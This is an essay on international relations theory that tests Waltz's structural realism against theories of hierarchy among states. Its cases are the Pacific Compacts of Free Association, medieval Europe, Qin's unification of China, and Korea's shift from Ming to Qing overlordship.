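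Broad hierarchies can affect what states do. In the nineteenth century European lawyers ranked countries by a "standard of civilisation", and European governments used it to justify exempting their citizens from Japanese courts. Japan then rewrote its legal codes on European lines, partly to get rid of these exemptions, which ended in 1899. But a structural realist can explain most of this without assuming that anyone accepted a European right to command Japan. Japan was weak, so it had to put up with the exemptions, and it copied the countries that had succeeded.

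For roughly this reason, McConaughey and colleagues think that only *governance* hierarchy threatens Waltz's picture. Even large differences in wealth or prestige leave states self-governing. But if one country decides part of another's defence policy by right, the other is no longer fully self-governing, and the line between domestic and international politics falls within its government.

McConaughey and colleagues propose comparing such arrangements by asking three questions about each. Does the centre make the same bargain with all its parts, or a different one with each? How freely can the central authorities act? Do the parts give the centre its powers, or does the centre give the parts theirs? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight types: the nation-state, the empire, and symmetric and asymmetric forms of the federation, the confederation and the conciliar system.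 They apply these categories to both present-day China and the British Empire. Hong Kong and Hunan have different bargains with Beijing, much as Canada and India had different bargains with London. Waltz's distinction between domestic and international politics separates these two cases. If the same categories explain both, domestic and international politics are less different than he supposed.

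### Three countries with no army of their own

The United States has an arrangement close to governance hierarchy in defence with three small Pacific island countries, the Federated States of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau. It administered them after the Second World War, and all three are now sovereign members of the United Nations. Each has signed a Compact of Free Association that gives the United States "full authority and responsibility" for security and defence matters.

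In practice this covers several of the actions on a list like Lake's. The United States may set up military facilities in the three countries and keep other countries' forces out. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, lists this second right, called "strategic denial", among the controls that the islanders have conceded. The governments must also refrain from actions that Washington, after consulting them, judges incompatible with its defence role. The Joint Economic Committee's *How the Renewed Compacts of Free Association Support U.S. ... Goals* describes the result as "unfettered, exclusive military access". In return the islanders get economic aid, a promise of defence, and the right to live and work in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Compacts of Free Association* reports that more than 94,000 of their citizens live there, including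 children born in the country. None of the three countries has a military, but over 1,000 of their citizens serve in the American military.

American and islander negotiators first agreed the Compacts in the 1980s and have revised them twice. The latest talks, from 2020 to 2024, were mostly about money. Congress approved the result in March 2024, with $7.1 billion in funding over twenty years. According to *New Compact of Free Association Agreements with Micronesia, the Marshall Islands, and Palau* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, $3.3 billion of that goes to Micronesia, $2.3 billion to the Marshall Islands and $889 million to Palau. The defence provisions did not change.

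The authority is partial, as Lake's account allows. The three countries run their own courts and schools and conduct their own diplomacy. When Congress approved the renewal, Palau and the Marshall Islands had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, while Micronesia had them with Beijing.

The Compacts are hard to reconcile with Waltz's claim that states are "like units". Neither Palau nor Costa Rica has an army, but Costa Rica could raise one. Palau differs more fundamentally from other states because the United States handles its defense, a central function of a state, and has the legal right to do so under the Compact.

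Waltz could have replied that these countries are too small to matter, since together they have fewer than 200,000 people. He had also argued that a sovereign state decides for itself how to cope with its problems, and may choose to limit its freedom by making commitments to others. On this view, the Compacts are an exercise of sovereignty. Voters in all three countries approved them, and each country can end its Compact through another vote. Palau's approval took a decade of referendums because its constitution at first required a three-quarters majority for anything that might let in nuclear weapons.

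The appeal to self-binding shows that the three countries are still sovereign, but it undermines functional likeness. If a state can hand its defence to another country and remain sovereign, we can't infer from its sovereignty which functions it performs. Waltz could insist that Palau still faces the *task* of defence and has merely found an unusual way of dealing with it, but the same is true of almost any community, including a town. The reply about size is better, because the Compacts refute functional likeness as a claim about all states but not as a claim about great powers.

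### Lords, vassals and the limits of the objection

In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a review of Waltz's book, John Ruggie (1983) raised a historical objection to functional likeness. He pointed out that medieval Europe was an anarchy by Waltz's own account, since neither pope nor emperor ruled over it, yet it differed greatly from the Europe of modern states. Cities, leagues of merchants, and even universities counted as legitimate political actors for some purposes, alongside kings and the papacy. A lord's rights over land came with obligations to another lord, and several people might hold titles to the same field. Two rulers could each be the other's vassal for different territories.

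The kings of England, for example, held the duchy of Aquitaine in south-western France as vassals of the king of France. In 1294 Philip IV summoned Edward I to answer before his court in Paris, as a lord could summon a vassal. When Edward failed to appear, Philip declared the duchy forfeit, and war followed. We could not infer from the relative strength of England and France that Edward was subordinate to Philip as duke of Aquitaine but independent of him as king of England.

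Ruggie argued that Waltz had dropped the functions of the units from his definition of structure because he misread the term "differentiation". Waltz took it to mean whether the units differ from one another, but in sociology, according to Ruggie, it means what separates them. Medieval rulers held overlapping and conditional rights, while modern states exclude one another from their territories, much as a modern landowner can keep others off his land. Ruggie considered the change from one arrangement to the other the most important in international politics for a thousand years, and Waltz's theory could neither describe nor explain it.

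Self-binding is a weak answer here, because a medieval duke didn't start out sovereign and then sign some of his rights away. But some of Ruggie's evidence supports Waltz on balancing. Ruggie cites the historian Joseph Strayer for the balancing that followed when popes claimed authority over the rulers of Europe, so political bodies that were not like units could still resist a power that threatened to dominate them. Waltz can therefore be wrong about functional likeness and still be right about much of balancing. The important question is whether authority stops weaker states from balancing.

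### Whether authority is only power in disguise

Realists can answer most of this argument with Waltz's claim that authority among states quickly reduces to capability. Weak states often say they obey out of duty, but saying so is easy and pleases the strong. On this view, "authority" is a polite name for a difference in capability, and Lake describes something real but explains it wrongly.

In 2008, Paul MacDonald and Lake debated in the journal International Security whether the relations Lake had studied were really relations of authority. Lake's measurements make the doubt reasonable. To compare many countries, he had to use things he could count, so he treated a country as more subordinate to the United States if it hosted more American troops and had fewer allies of its own. Countries that accept American authority might fit that description, but so might countries that the United States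 dominates by strength alone, or that simply want help against a dangerous neighbour. Since Lake counts a right to punish as part of authority, the presence of troops doesn't show which explanation is correct.

MacDonald (2017), in *Embedded authority*, treats hierarchy between states as a real authority relationship that can't be reduced to the dynamics of anarchy, but he thinks scholars picture it too much like authority inside a state. Between states, he argues, authority depends less on written law than on informal practice and subtle manipulation, and the dominant side shares it with local intermediaries. British rule over the Indian princes worked somewhat like this. A prince kept his throne and court, while a British official "advised" him and the British controlled his dealings with other rulers.

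MacDonald also quotes Lake's earlier work, which explained hierarchy by weighing its burdens. Lake conceded there that dominant states might find some voluntarily negotiated hierarchies nearly too burdensome to accept, and he explained those cases by "coercion by technologically superior polities" instead. If that is right, the exchange of order for obedience may work best for limited authority, and the most complete hierarchies may result more from force.

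### What would tell authority from capability

A little algebra makes it clearer what evidence could help. Suppose A gives B an order that would cost B an amount *c* to obey. If B disobeys, there is a chance *p* that A will punish it, and the punishment would do harm *F*. B would also lose benefits worth *b*, such as aid. Finally, let *d* be the weight that B gives to a duty to obey. B complies if

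*pF* + *b* + *d* > *c*.

A realist who thinks authority is just power holds that *d* is zero, or at least that it quickly falls to zero when A weakens. Lake's argument requires *d* to be large enough to change what B does. Nobody can observe *d*, so evidence for it must come from cases in which the other terms are too small to explain obedience.

One kind of case is *compliance when no force is in prospect*. If *p* is close to zero and B still obeys, fear isn't the reason. Hurd points out that coercion needs heavy spending on surveillance, so a dominant state that hardly watches its subordinates can't be relying much on punishment. The Compacts are good evidence against coercion, because it is hard to find anyone in Palau who obeys because they expect an American invasion. But they are poor evidence for duty, because Palau's $889 million comes to about $44 million a year for a country of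 fewer than 20,000 people, and *b* alone might be enough to explain its compliance.

The other is *obedience that outlasts a loss of capability*. Suppose *c* is 10, *p* is 0.2, *F* is 40 and *b* is 3. Fear and benefits come to 11, so B obeys whether or not it feels any duty. If A then loses half its strength, the worst punishment it could inflict falls to 20, and fear and benefits come to only 7. If B still obeys, *d* must be more than 3. If B stops as soon as it safely can, the duty was small or nonexistent.

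A historian would need to check for other explanations of B's obedience after A declines. B may not have noticed that A is weaker, or may expect A to recover and punish disobedience. A new enemy next door may also have made A's protection more valuable to B, even though A has less to give. Continued obedience would therefore be weak evidence of authority after two years, but strong evidence after thirty years with no new enemy.

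Lake's idea of partial authority can also be checked by looking at which orders B disobeys. If B accepts A's commands only on actions 1 to 5, it should resist an order about action 6 even when that order is no more burdensome and A is just as able to punish disobedience. If power alone explained obedience, B's resistance would depend on how burdensome the order is and what the penalties are, with no reason to expect a break between actions 5 and 6. Governments' explanations for refusing can also help, because objecting that an order is too expensive is different from objecting that A has no right to give it. Governments often give such explanations, although they may choose whichever one they think will work.

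### What each view predicts

Lake derives four effects from his account. Subordinate states spend less of their income on defence than other states. They are also more open to trade, above all with other subordinates of the same dominant state, because they worry less about depending on foreigners when a dominant state they trust enforces the rules. Dominant states are more likely to help a subordinate in a crisis than to help another country, but they do not do so every time, because a subordinate sure of rescue might pick fights. Subordinates also tend to join the dominant state's wars, even when they have no immediate stake in them.

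Lake's example of following is Latin America, where nearly all states joined the United States in the two world wars, often contributing little or nothing to the fighting. The timing of their declarations in the second war only partly supports his account. Nine republics in Central America and the Caribbean declared war within days of Pearl Harbor, which fits it well. Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela waited until February 1945, when states had to declare war to be invited to the founding conference of the United Nations, so self-interest explains their decisions at least as well as duty does.

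When several neighbours accept the same dominant state, Lake expects the effects to strengthen one another. Each knows that the dominant state protects and restrains the others too, so it has less to fear from them. He therefore doubts that spontaneous cooperation under anarchy produced the regions where war has become hard to imagine. He thinks many of them began as hierarchies in which one state kept the peace.

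Put together with Waltz's argument, this gives a set of general expectations about how other states will treat a very strong one.

| Other states | Structural realists expect them to | Hierarchy theorists expect them to |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Balance, and recruit weaker states where they can | Balance too, but find the strong state's subordinates hard to recruit |
| Subordinates | Comply while they must, keep some means of their own, and turn away when it becomes safe | Rely on the dominant state, follow it into wars, and stay after leaving becomes safe, unless it fails to protect them or exceeds its authority |
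| Unattached states | Act much like subordinates of similar strength and position | Provide for themselves as Waltz described, unless they think the order on offer is worth some of their sovereignty |

Comparing subordinate states with unattached ones helps to decide between the two views. If two countries are similarly strong and equally exposed to the same great power, but only one has accepted its authority, Lake's view implies that they should treat it differently. They should treat it in much the same way if authority is nothing more than capability. The behaviour of rival great powers does little to settle the question, because they are under nobody's authority, which is the position Waltz described.

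Such pairs are hard to find, and they can mislead. A country that already trusts the great power is more likely to accept its authority, so the trust might explain both the acceptance and the good behaviour afterwards. Following a single country through a change is often safer. Researchers can compare a state's behaviour before and after it enters or leaves a hierarchy, if its own strength and its neighbours stay much the same. They can also look at whether a state goes on obeying after the dominant state has lost the means to punish it.

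## Qin's conquest of the Chinese states, to 221 BCE

Waltz's theory allows an anarchic system to become a hierarchy, but it implies that states threatened with conquest will usually prevent this. They failed to do so in ancient China, where seven large states competed for supremacy in the Warring States period (usually dated 475 to 221 BCE) and Qin conquered the other six. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), points out that Waltz had cited these states as evidence that free competition produces similar conduct everywhere. She agrees with him about the conduct, but asks why competition so much like Europe's led to a single empire.

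The Zhou kings were once China's overlords, with authority over the lords to whom they had granted land, until a tribal attack in 771 BCE broke their military power. They kept a little of their authority afterwards. In 453 BCE three clans divided the great state of Jin among themselves without waiting for the Zhou king's permission, but fifty years later they still wanted him to recognise them as lawful rulers. By the late fourth century BCE most of the main rulers were also calling themselves kings.

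### The seven states and their early balances

| State | Where it lay | When Qin conquered it |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | West, in the Wei River valley | |
| Han | Centre; the smallest of the seven | 230 BCE |
| Zhao | North | 228 BCE |
| Wei | Centre | 225 BCE |
| Chu | South, along the Yangzi | 223 BCE |
| Yan | North-east, around modern Beijing | 222 BCE |
| Qi | East, in modern Shandong | 221 BCE |

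For about three centuries these states and their predecessors behaved much as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu's push north in 656 BCE, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wei, one of the three states carved out of Jin, attacked Zhao and then Han in the mid-fourth century, and Qi intervened and defeated it both times. Qin sometimes helped keep the balance too. In 505 BCE it saved Chu from conquest by Wu, a rising state in the south-east.

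### How Qin rose

Qin was then one of the weaker great powers, and it lost much land to Wei between 419 and 385 BCE. In 356 BCE its ruler began reforms under Shang Yang, a minister who had come from Wei. The government granted land to every registered man, taxed away most of what he produced beyond subsistence, and conscripted him. A soldier who brought back an enemy's head could earn land and a rank, while a deserter faced torture or death. Noble birth no longer entitled anyone to office, and officials tracked the population household by household. Other states, especially Wei, had already tried much of this, but Qin did it more thoroughly.

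Qin became more aggressive as it grew stronger. By Hui's count, it started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before 356 BCE, and 51 of the 95 after that. It also used deception. After Qi defeated Wei in 341 BCE, Shang Yang invaded Wei, invited the opposing commander to peace talks and took him prisoner.

In the 330s and 320s BCE some diplomats began to urge a *hezong*, an alliance of the weaker states against Qin. Qin responded with *lianheng*, a policy of splitting its opponents and dealing with them separately. In 312 BCE Qi and Chu were allied, and each was stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice without much planning, losing two cities and 600 *li* of Chu's territory.

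Qin did not match Qi's power until around 288 BCE. Four years later a coalition that included Qin crushed Qi, which never became a great power again. The coalition had successfully balanced against Qi, but it had also removed the state best placed to resist Qin. In 279 BCE Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could attack Chu without worrying about its rear. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. In 262 BCE Qin went to war with Zhao. Zhao's army held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have the army's able commander dismissed. Qin destroyed the army in 260 BCE. The chronicles give a death toll of some 400,000, which is probably an exaggeration.

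By 257 BCE Qin held about half the territory of the system. Ten years later an alliance under a single Wei general still drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin paid people at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king removed him, and the alliance fell apart. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that.

From 236 BCE Qin set out to conquer its rivals outright rather than taking their territory piece by piece. Li Si, an adviser to King Zheng of Qin, warned that if the king moved slowly, the other states might recover and form another *hezong* (an alliance against Qin). Qin therefore combined its campaigns with large bribes, and each state fought largely alone. Yan tried and failed to have King Zheng assassinated in 227 BCE. Qin sent 600,000 men against Chu. Qi stood aside while the others fell, and surrendered last. King Zheng then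 took the title of First Emperor.

### Why the others did not stop it

Qin fought 51 offensive wars after 356 BCE, but other states formed alliances in response only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin without doing lasting damage.

Hui's explanation starts from the problem of collective action. Suppose that stopping Qin would be worth 10 to each of the six states and would take resources worth 24 in all. If they contributed equally, each would give 4 and come out 6 ahead. A state that had to stop Qin alone would lose 14, while a state that left the work to the other five would gain the full 10. So each had a reason to leave the work to the others, and Qin could add to it by offering land. The six also attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. While they fought, Qin could often seize territory from one of them with few losses.

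Qin's rivals copied reforms too late or failed to sustain them. The Chinese states had been copying one another for generations, as Waltz would expect, but reform takes power from people who will fight to keep it. In Chu, nobles murdered the reforming minister Wu Qi in 381 BCE, as soon as the king who had protected him was dead, and much of his work lapsed. Shang Yang also died violently after losing his patron, but Qin kept his reforms. By the time Qin was plainly the greatest danger, in 284 BCE, every rival except Zhao had suffered heavy defeats, which left them least able to reform when they had the most reason to. Qin made recovery harder still by killing large numbers of defeated soldiers.

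As Qin expanded, each conquest of a given size also raised the ratio of its strength to its rivals' by more than the last, because Qin gained what they lost. Suppose Qin starts with 20 units of strength and its rivals have 80 between them. If Qin takes 10 from them, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.43. Taking another 10 raises it to 0.67, and another 10 to 1. This works only if the conqueror can use what it takes. Qin could, because its officials turned captured land into counties that supplied taxes and recruits, and its armies used the nearer conquests as bases for the next.

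The most entertaining stories, including the one about the 600 *li*, come from works that scholars compiled under a later dynasty, and they may be embellished. The overall pattern of many attacks and few coalitions does not depend on these stories.

Not every failure to resist Qin counts against Waltz's theory. In 312 BCE Qin was still weaker than Qi or Chu, so other states had no special reason to combine against it. After 257 BCE, by Hui's estimate, all six rivals together could no longer match Qin, and Waltz did not expect states to join a hopeless coalition. The period between 284 and 257 BCE is the fairest test of the theory. Zhao made peace with Qin in 279 BCE, which is exactly what a state worried about its survival should have avoided. Wei and Chu sent armies that saved Zhao's capital in 257 BCE, but by then Zhao had lost its main army and was no longer a serious opponent for Qin.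 Waltz's theory therefore does poorly in this period, although the rescue of Zhao's capital gives it some support.

### Why Europe took another course

Hui compares China with Europe between 1495 and 1815, where several states tried for supremacy and none kept it. She attributes much of the difference to how rulers raised armies and money. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous interest rates and sold public offices. Hui calls these methods "self-weakening expedients" because they produced troops quickly but left the state poorer and less able to govern what it conquered. Wars often changed little because neither side could defeat the other decisively.

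Revolutionary France changed this by introducing mass conscription and more uniform taxes. In Hui's view, Napoleon came close to putting Europe on China's path to unification by 1810. But France's new strength alarmed the other European powers at once, whereas Qin had seemed for decades to be only recovering its old position. Napoleon also depended on allies, who supplied about half of the 600,000 men he took into Russia in 1812 and could change sides afterwards. King Zheng had raised an army of the same size against Chu from Qin's own population. And Britain could borrow cheaply enough to pay for coalitions against Napoleon.

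Hui argues persuasively that Europe's balance of power was not guaranteed. She is less able to show which difference between Europe and China mattered most, because there are only two cases and at least half a dozen differences, so almost any ranking would fit. She does address some rival explanations, noting that mountains and rivers divided the Chinese states too and doubting that ancient weapons favoured the attacker more than artillery did. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that balancing coalitions against would-be dominant powers formed frequently in Europe.

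### Whether China was an exception

Hui was one of nine scholars who tested the theory on a wider range of systems in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The companion book's eight case studies cover the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before 221 BCE, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. Hui wrote the chapter on China, so the project does not provide a second, independent assessment of Qin.

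Kaufman and colleagues examined both the outcomes of the systems and the conduct of states. They classed a system as balanced if it had two or more great powers, and as mainly hierarchical if a single state dominated most of the others politically and militarily. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check a power that might dominate the whole system. Joining that power against a local enemy did not count. They included conduct partly out of fairness to balance-of-power theory, which would have failed immediately if judged on outcomes alone. They write that the outcome was repeatedly hegemony. Assyria, Rome, the Maurya kings of India and Qin each came to rule most of the system around them. The clearest case of a strong power being stopped is Persia's failure to conquer Greece in the fifth century BCE.

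Two of the conditions they discuss fit the Chinese case especially well. One is administrative capacity, since an empire that can govern its conquests and draw on their resources grows stronger with each success. The other is whether new powers can enter from outside. Russia and later the United States entered the European contest and helped restore the balance of power, but no outside power rescued Qi or Chu. Geography had no consistent effect, since the sea hindered Persia's advance into Greece but helped the Romans expand.

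*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) challenged the article, and a reply appeared in the same volume of the journal. How strongly the evidence counts against the theory depends on how the theory is read. A few clear failures refute the claim that balances form everywhere, but a test of the weaker claim that they usually form depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Famous ancient cases may be unrepresentative, because empires leave more monuments and records than systems that never produced an empire. The theory's supporters took most of their own evidence from Europe, which is not a random sample either.

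Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that equilibrium is not the "normal condition" of international politics. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, published on Duck of Minerva, he wrote that a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive, one that keeps Waltz's account of the pressures on states but drops his predictions about how whole systems turn out. China fits that version quite well, since its states felt pressure to balance and often did so for three centuries, but the system still ended under one ruler.

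### Conquest first, consent afterwards

Qin's conquest is difficult for Waltz to explain, but it gives hierarchy theorists little support either. Lake describes dominant states that gain authority by providing order, whereas Qin gained its position by breaking promises and slaughtering armies. Submitting to Qin did not protect Han, whose king asked to become a vassal in 233 BCE. Qin annexed his country three years later, which supports Waltz's warning that a protector can change its mind.

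After his victory, the First Emperor sought approval by touring the conquered east and putting up inscribed stones that praised him for ending the wars. He also standardised the script, weights and measures, which made life easier for merchants and officials. But he demanded heavy taxes and forced labour, and started new wars on the frontiers. He died in 210 BCE, and rebellion broke out the next year. Within about a year rebels had revived all six of the conquered states, and in 206 BCE, some fifteen years after unification, the dynasty fell. Any duty people may have felt to obey Qin did not last long once they stopped fearing it.

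The Han dynasty, unrelated to the old state of Han, reunited the country in 202 BCE and held it for about four centuries, with one interruption. It kept much of Qin's administrative machinery but reduced the tax on land, and at first left much of the east to kings with considerable freedom. This looks more like the exchange of order for obedience that Lake describes. But force remained important, and when seven of the kings revolted in 154 BCE, the emperor's armies defeated them. Lake's account may help to explain why unified rule lasted under the Han, but Qin had created it by conquest, and after 221 BCE no separate states were left to accept or refuse Qin's authority.

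Balances of power did return to China, mostly because empires broke up from within. After the Han dynasty fell in 220 CE, three kingdoms divided the country, and the two weaker ones usually allied against the strongest, as Waltz would expect. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, which covers this period among others, argues that when one of three powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. The strongest kingdom conquered one rival in 263. A new dynasty then took over that kingdom and conquered the other rival in 280.

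## Korea under Ming and Qing China

From 1392 until the late nineteenth century, the kings of Chosŏn Korea acknowledged the emperor of China as their superior but ran their own country. China was far larger, and Korea had no neighbour strong enough to help balance against it, so Korea's deference alone is consistent with either view. The two views differ on how Korea should have responded when the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) weakened and the Manchus, a people from beyond Korea's northern border, grew strong. If Korea deferred out of fear, it should have changed sides about as soon as the Manchus became the greater danger. If it believed it owed the Ming obedience, it should have stayed loyal longer, even if that did it some harm.

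### What the tributary relation required

When a king of Korea died, his court reported the death to the emperor and asked him to confirm the heir. The emperor then gave the dead king a posthumous title and the heir the title of king, a practice called *investiture*. Korea also sent three regular embassies a year, for the New Year and for the birthdays of the emperor and an imperial prince, as Ji-Young Lee explains in *Diplomatic ritual as a power resource* (2013). Korea used the Chinese calendar and dated its official documents by the year of the Ming emperor's reign.

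Korea's king kept his own army, taxes, courts and officials. In 1419 Korea sent more than 200 ships against pirates on the Japanese island of Tsushima. But in 1459 the Ming objected when the king gave titles to chiefs of the Jurchens, who were ancestors of the Manchus. Those chiefs already held Ming titles. On Lake's scale, the arrangement looks most like a sphere of influence.

Korea's submission to the Ming began in good part out of fear. In 1388 the Ming demanded territory in northern Korea, and the ruling Korean dynasty sent an army to fight for it. The army's commander turned back, seized power and founded a new dynasty, Chosŏn. He pledged submission to the Ming and kept the territory. When his son T'aejong heard that the Ming had invaded Vietnam, he told his officials to serve the Ming faithfully while strengthening their fortifications and storing supplies. Hui (2023), in *‘Getting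 Asia right’*, cites these instructions among many signs that Korean deference concealed resentment. In the early decades the Ming also demanded people as tribute, a practice inherited from the Mongols. Huh (2024), reviewing a book by Sixiang Wang, reports its argument that nothing in the tributary system made the relationship stable, so Korean diplomats worked to make it stable by holding the Ming to the standards of a moral empire.

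Korea also gained from the arrangement. Its embassies brought back goods and books, and when the first Ming emperor wanted them to come only once every three years, the Koreans asked to send three a year. Investiture also helped kings at home. Lee finds that from the middle of the Chosŏn period, a king without it was exposed to attack from his Korean opponents. This let the Ming put pressure on kings with little effort, and they raised questions about four of the sixteen successions she studied.

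The Ming normally kept no garrison or governor in Korea. Hurd's test for coercion is heavy spending on enforcement, so coercion can't explain two centuries of Korean compliance very well, though the benefits Korea received might.

### The Japanese invasions, 1592 to 1598

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just reunified Japan, wanted to conquer China and asked Korea to let his army through. Korea refused. In 1592 more than 150,000 Japanese troops landed in the south and took Seoul within three weeks. King Sŏnjo fled to the Chinese border and asked the Ming for help. The Ming first sent a few thousand men, who failed, and then an army of about 40,000, which retook P'yŏngyang early in 1593. China and Japan then negotiated for years and largely shut the Koreans out. Hideyoshi attacked again in 1597, and his army went home after he died the next year. *The Imjin Wars in Korea* (Dispatches from Turtle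 Island, 2023) quotes the historian Sheila Miyoshi Jager's estimate that nearly two million Koreans, a fifth of the population, died.

Lake expects a dominant state to help a subordinate in trouble, and the Ming helped Korea when Hideyoshi invaded. But Hideyoshi had announced that he would invade China too, and almost any government would rather fight an invader on its neighbour's land than on its own. Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, draws on the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang's finding that the Ming sent troops reluctantly, to keep the war out of China. The war cost them more than 7.8 million taels of silver, roughly two years of the state's income.

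The Ming's conduct after the war is more informative. They had an army in Korea, King Sŏnjo owed them his throne, and some Ming officials had proposed taking over the country. Yet by 1600 the army had gone home and Sŏnjo was still king. The political scientist David Kang, who has made the best-known case for a stable East Asian hierarchy, argues that the Ming could have moved against Korea. Wang replies that they were too weak, since their military power had been declining ever since the Mongols routed them in 1449. He seems right that annexation would have been ruinous. But even a weakened Ming could have kept a garrison at P'yŏngyang or insisted on choosing the king's ministers. They did neither, so weakness does not fully explain their restraint.

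### The change of overlord, 1619 to 1637

In 1618 the Manchus went to war with the Ming, who called on Korea for troops. King Kwanghaegun delayed, then sent about 13,000 men. The Manchus won the campaign, the Korean commander surrendered, and many people suspected that the king had told him to. Kwanghaegun then stayed on speaking terms with both sides. This was hedging, which is what a structural realist would have advised.

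In 1623 a group of officials overthrew King Gwanghaegun. One of their charges was that he had betrayed the Ming, who had saved the country in the 1590s. They made his nephew Injo king and returned to a more openly pro-Ming policy, though the Ming were losing ground.

The Manchus invaded in 1627. Korea agreed to treat their ruler as an elder brother but would not renounce the Ming. In 1636 the Manchu ruler, Hong Taiji, proclaimed himself emperor of a new dynasty, the Qing, and two Korean envoys at the ceremony refused to bow to him. He invaded that winter and trapped King Injo in a mountain fortress near Seoul. After about six weeks Injo came out and knelt to him.

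Korea had to break with the Ming and adopt the Qing calendar. It also had to send two princes as hostages, supply troops for Qing campaigns, stop building fortifications, return refugees and pay tribute every year. Hui notes that several of these terms came from Mongol practice and were not typical of Chinese tradition.

By 1636 the Ming could do little to punish Korea for leaving or to help it if it stayed, whereas the Qing army was a few days' ride from Seoul. Fear and benefit both gave the Korean court reason to grant Hong Taiji the title he wanted. It refused, which suggests that a sense of duty mattered greatly to it.

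A realist has two good answers. The first is that Korea was balancing against the Manchus, who were close and aggressive. The Ming still ruled well over 100 million people, and nobody knew that the dynasty would fall within eight years. Walt's theory would predict that Korea would side with the Ming. This explains why Korea preferred a Ming victory. It explains less well why Korea refused to bow to Hong Taiji, because a state trying to survive could have flattered him while it rebuilt its army.

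The other answer is that Injo had taken the throne in the name of loyalty to the Ming, so abandoning them would have weakened his claim to it. That is probably true, but a charge of disloyalty could threaten him only if enough powerful Koreans believed Korea had a duty to the Ming. Anyone who gives this answer therefore accepts much of what hierarchy theorists want to show.

After the Qing defeated Korea, the Korean court obeyed them, sending embassies and even providing ships and men against the Ming. Whatever duty the court felt to the Ming was strong enough for it to risk invasion, but not to accept destruction. A review published by the USC US-China Institute points out that the tribute system had no way of recognising a change in relative power except through war. That fits Korea, which fought two wars with its new overlord before accepting its rank.

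### Loyalty to a dynasty that had gone

In 1644 rebels took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. The Qing then drove the rebels out and began to conquer the rest of China. Many educated Koreans regarded the Qing as barbarians with no right to the throne. In private writings and on gravestones they kept counting years from the accession of the emperor who died in 1644, and some still did so in the nineteenth century. In 1704 King Sukchong built an altar in the palace grounds to the Ming emperor who had sent the army in 1592. The court kept up the rites there for nearly two hundred years and did not draw Qing envoys' attention to them.

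The Ming could no longer punish or reward anyone after they fell, so Korea's continued devotion to them is good evidence that its earlier deference had involved more than fear and profit, at least among the elite. This devotion also flattered the Koreans, since it let them think of their country as the last home of true civilisation. Hui finds the same idea in Japan and Vietnam, each of which came to see itself as the new centre.

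When loyalty to the Ming risked war with the Qing, though, Korea deferred to Qing power. King Hyojong, who had been one of the hostages, prepared for a war of revenge in the 1650s but never began it. In the same decade Korea sent musketeers to help the Qing fight the Russians on the Amur River. In the 1670s a great rebellion tied down the Qing armies in southern China, and some officials in Seoul urged an attack, but the court stayed out. Waltz's claim that authority quickly reduces to capability therefore mostly describes what Korea's government did after 1637, though it is wrong about what these Koreans believed.

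### Kang's war data

Kang calls China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan "Sinicized" because they had adopted so much Chinese culture. He argues that they rarely fought one another because they accepted a common ranking with China at the top. To support this argument, Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016) built a dataset of over 1,100 entries in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*. They concluded that international hierarchies are stable because of cultural consensus and not simply because of differences in material power.

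The entries come from chronologies of wars that modern Chinese and Korean military historians compiled from court annals. Kang (2014), in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, warns that the Chinese chronology mixes major wars with minor incidents, some of which involved no force, so not every entry can be counted as a war. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, added Vietnamese records and coded each incident by type of conflict and by participants, such as states, nomads, pirates or rebels. The annals rarely give casualties, so the researchers could not use the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths and instead used the descriptions to separate wars from border skirmishes.

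The article lists 279 incidents in Vietnam between 1365 and 1789. Of these, 100 were revolts or other internal conflicts, 89 were struggles over who should rule, 69 were part of interstate wars and 18 were border skirmishes. Most of the interstate war incidents date from the Ming occupation of 1407 to 1428. The article gives the number of years with interstate war as 27 in one place and 39 in another, out of roughly 400. Vietnamese rulers seem to have worried much more about rebels than about China, which is not what Waltz would lead one to expect from a country beside a much more powerful one.

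Whether the four states fought few wars with each other depends heavily on which wars are counted. Hui goes through Kang's own list of major wars and shows how much Kang leaves out. Kang excludes the Manchu invasions of Korea and China because he classes the Manchus as nomads, but he treats their dynasty as the head of the Confucian order once they have conquered China. The table starts from Kang's rule and adds the disputed cases one at a time.

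| Conflicts included, 1368–1841 | Number of wars |
|---|---|
| The Ming invasion of Vietnam and Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea (Kang's count) | 2 |
| Plus the Qing expedition to Vietnam in 1788 | 3 |
| Plus the two Manchu invasions of Korea | 5 |
| Plus the Manchu conquest of China and the Qing conquest of Xinjiang | 7 |

China also fought nomads on its frontier more than 250 times, according to the count from Kang's book that Turchin gives in *Pax Sinica AD 1368-1841*. Kang acknowledges these fights and argues that China had one kind of relationship with its settled neighbours and another with the steppe. Even five wars among four countries in 474 years is not many. But leaving out the Manchu invasions removes the only time in the period when Korea had to choose between overlords, with authority on one side and capability on the other.

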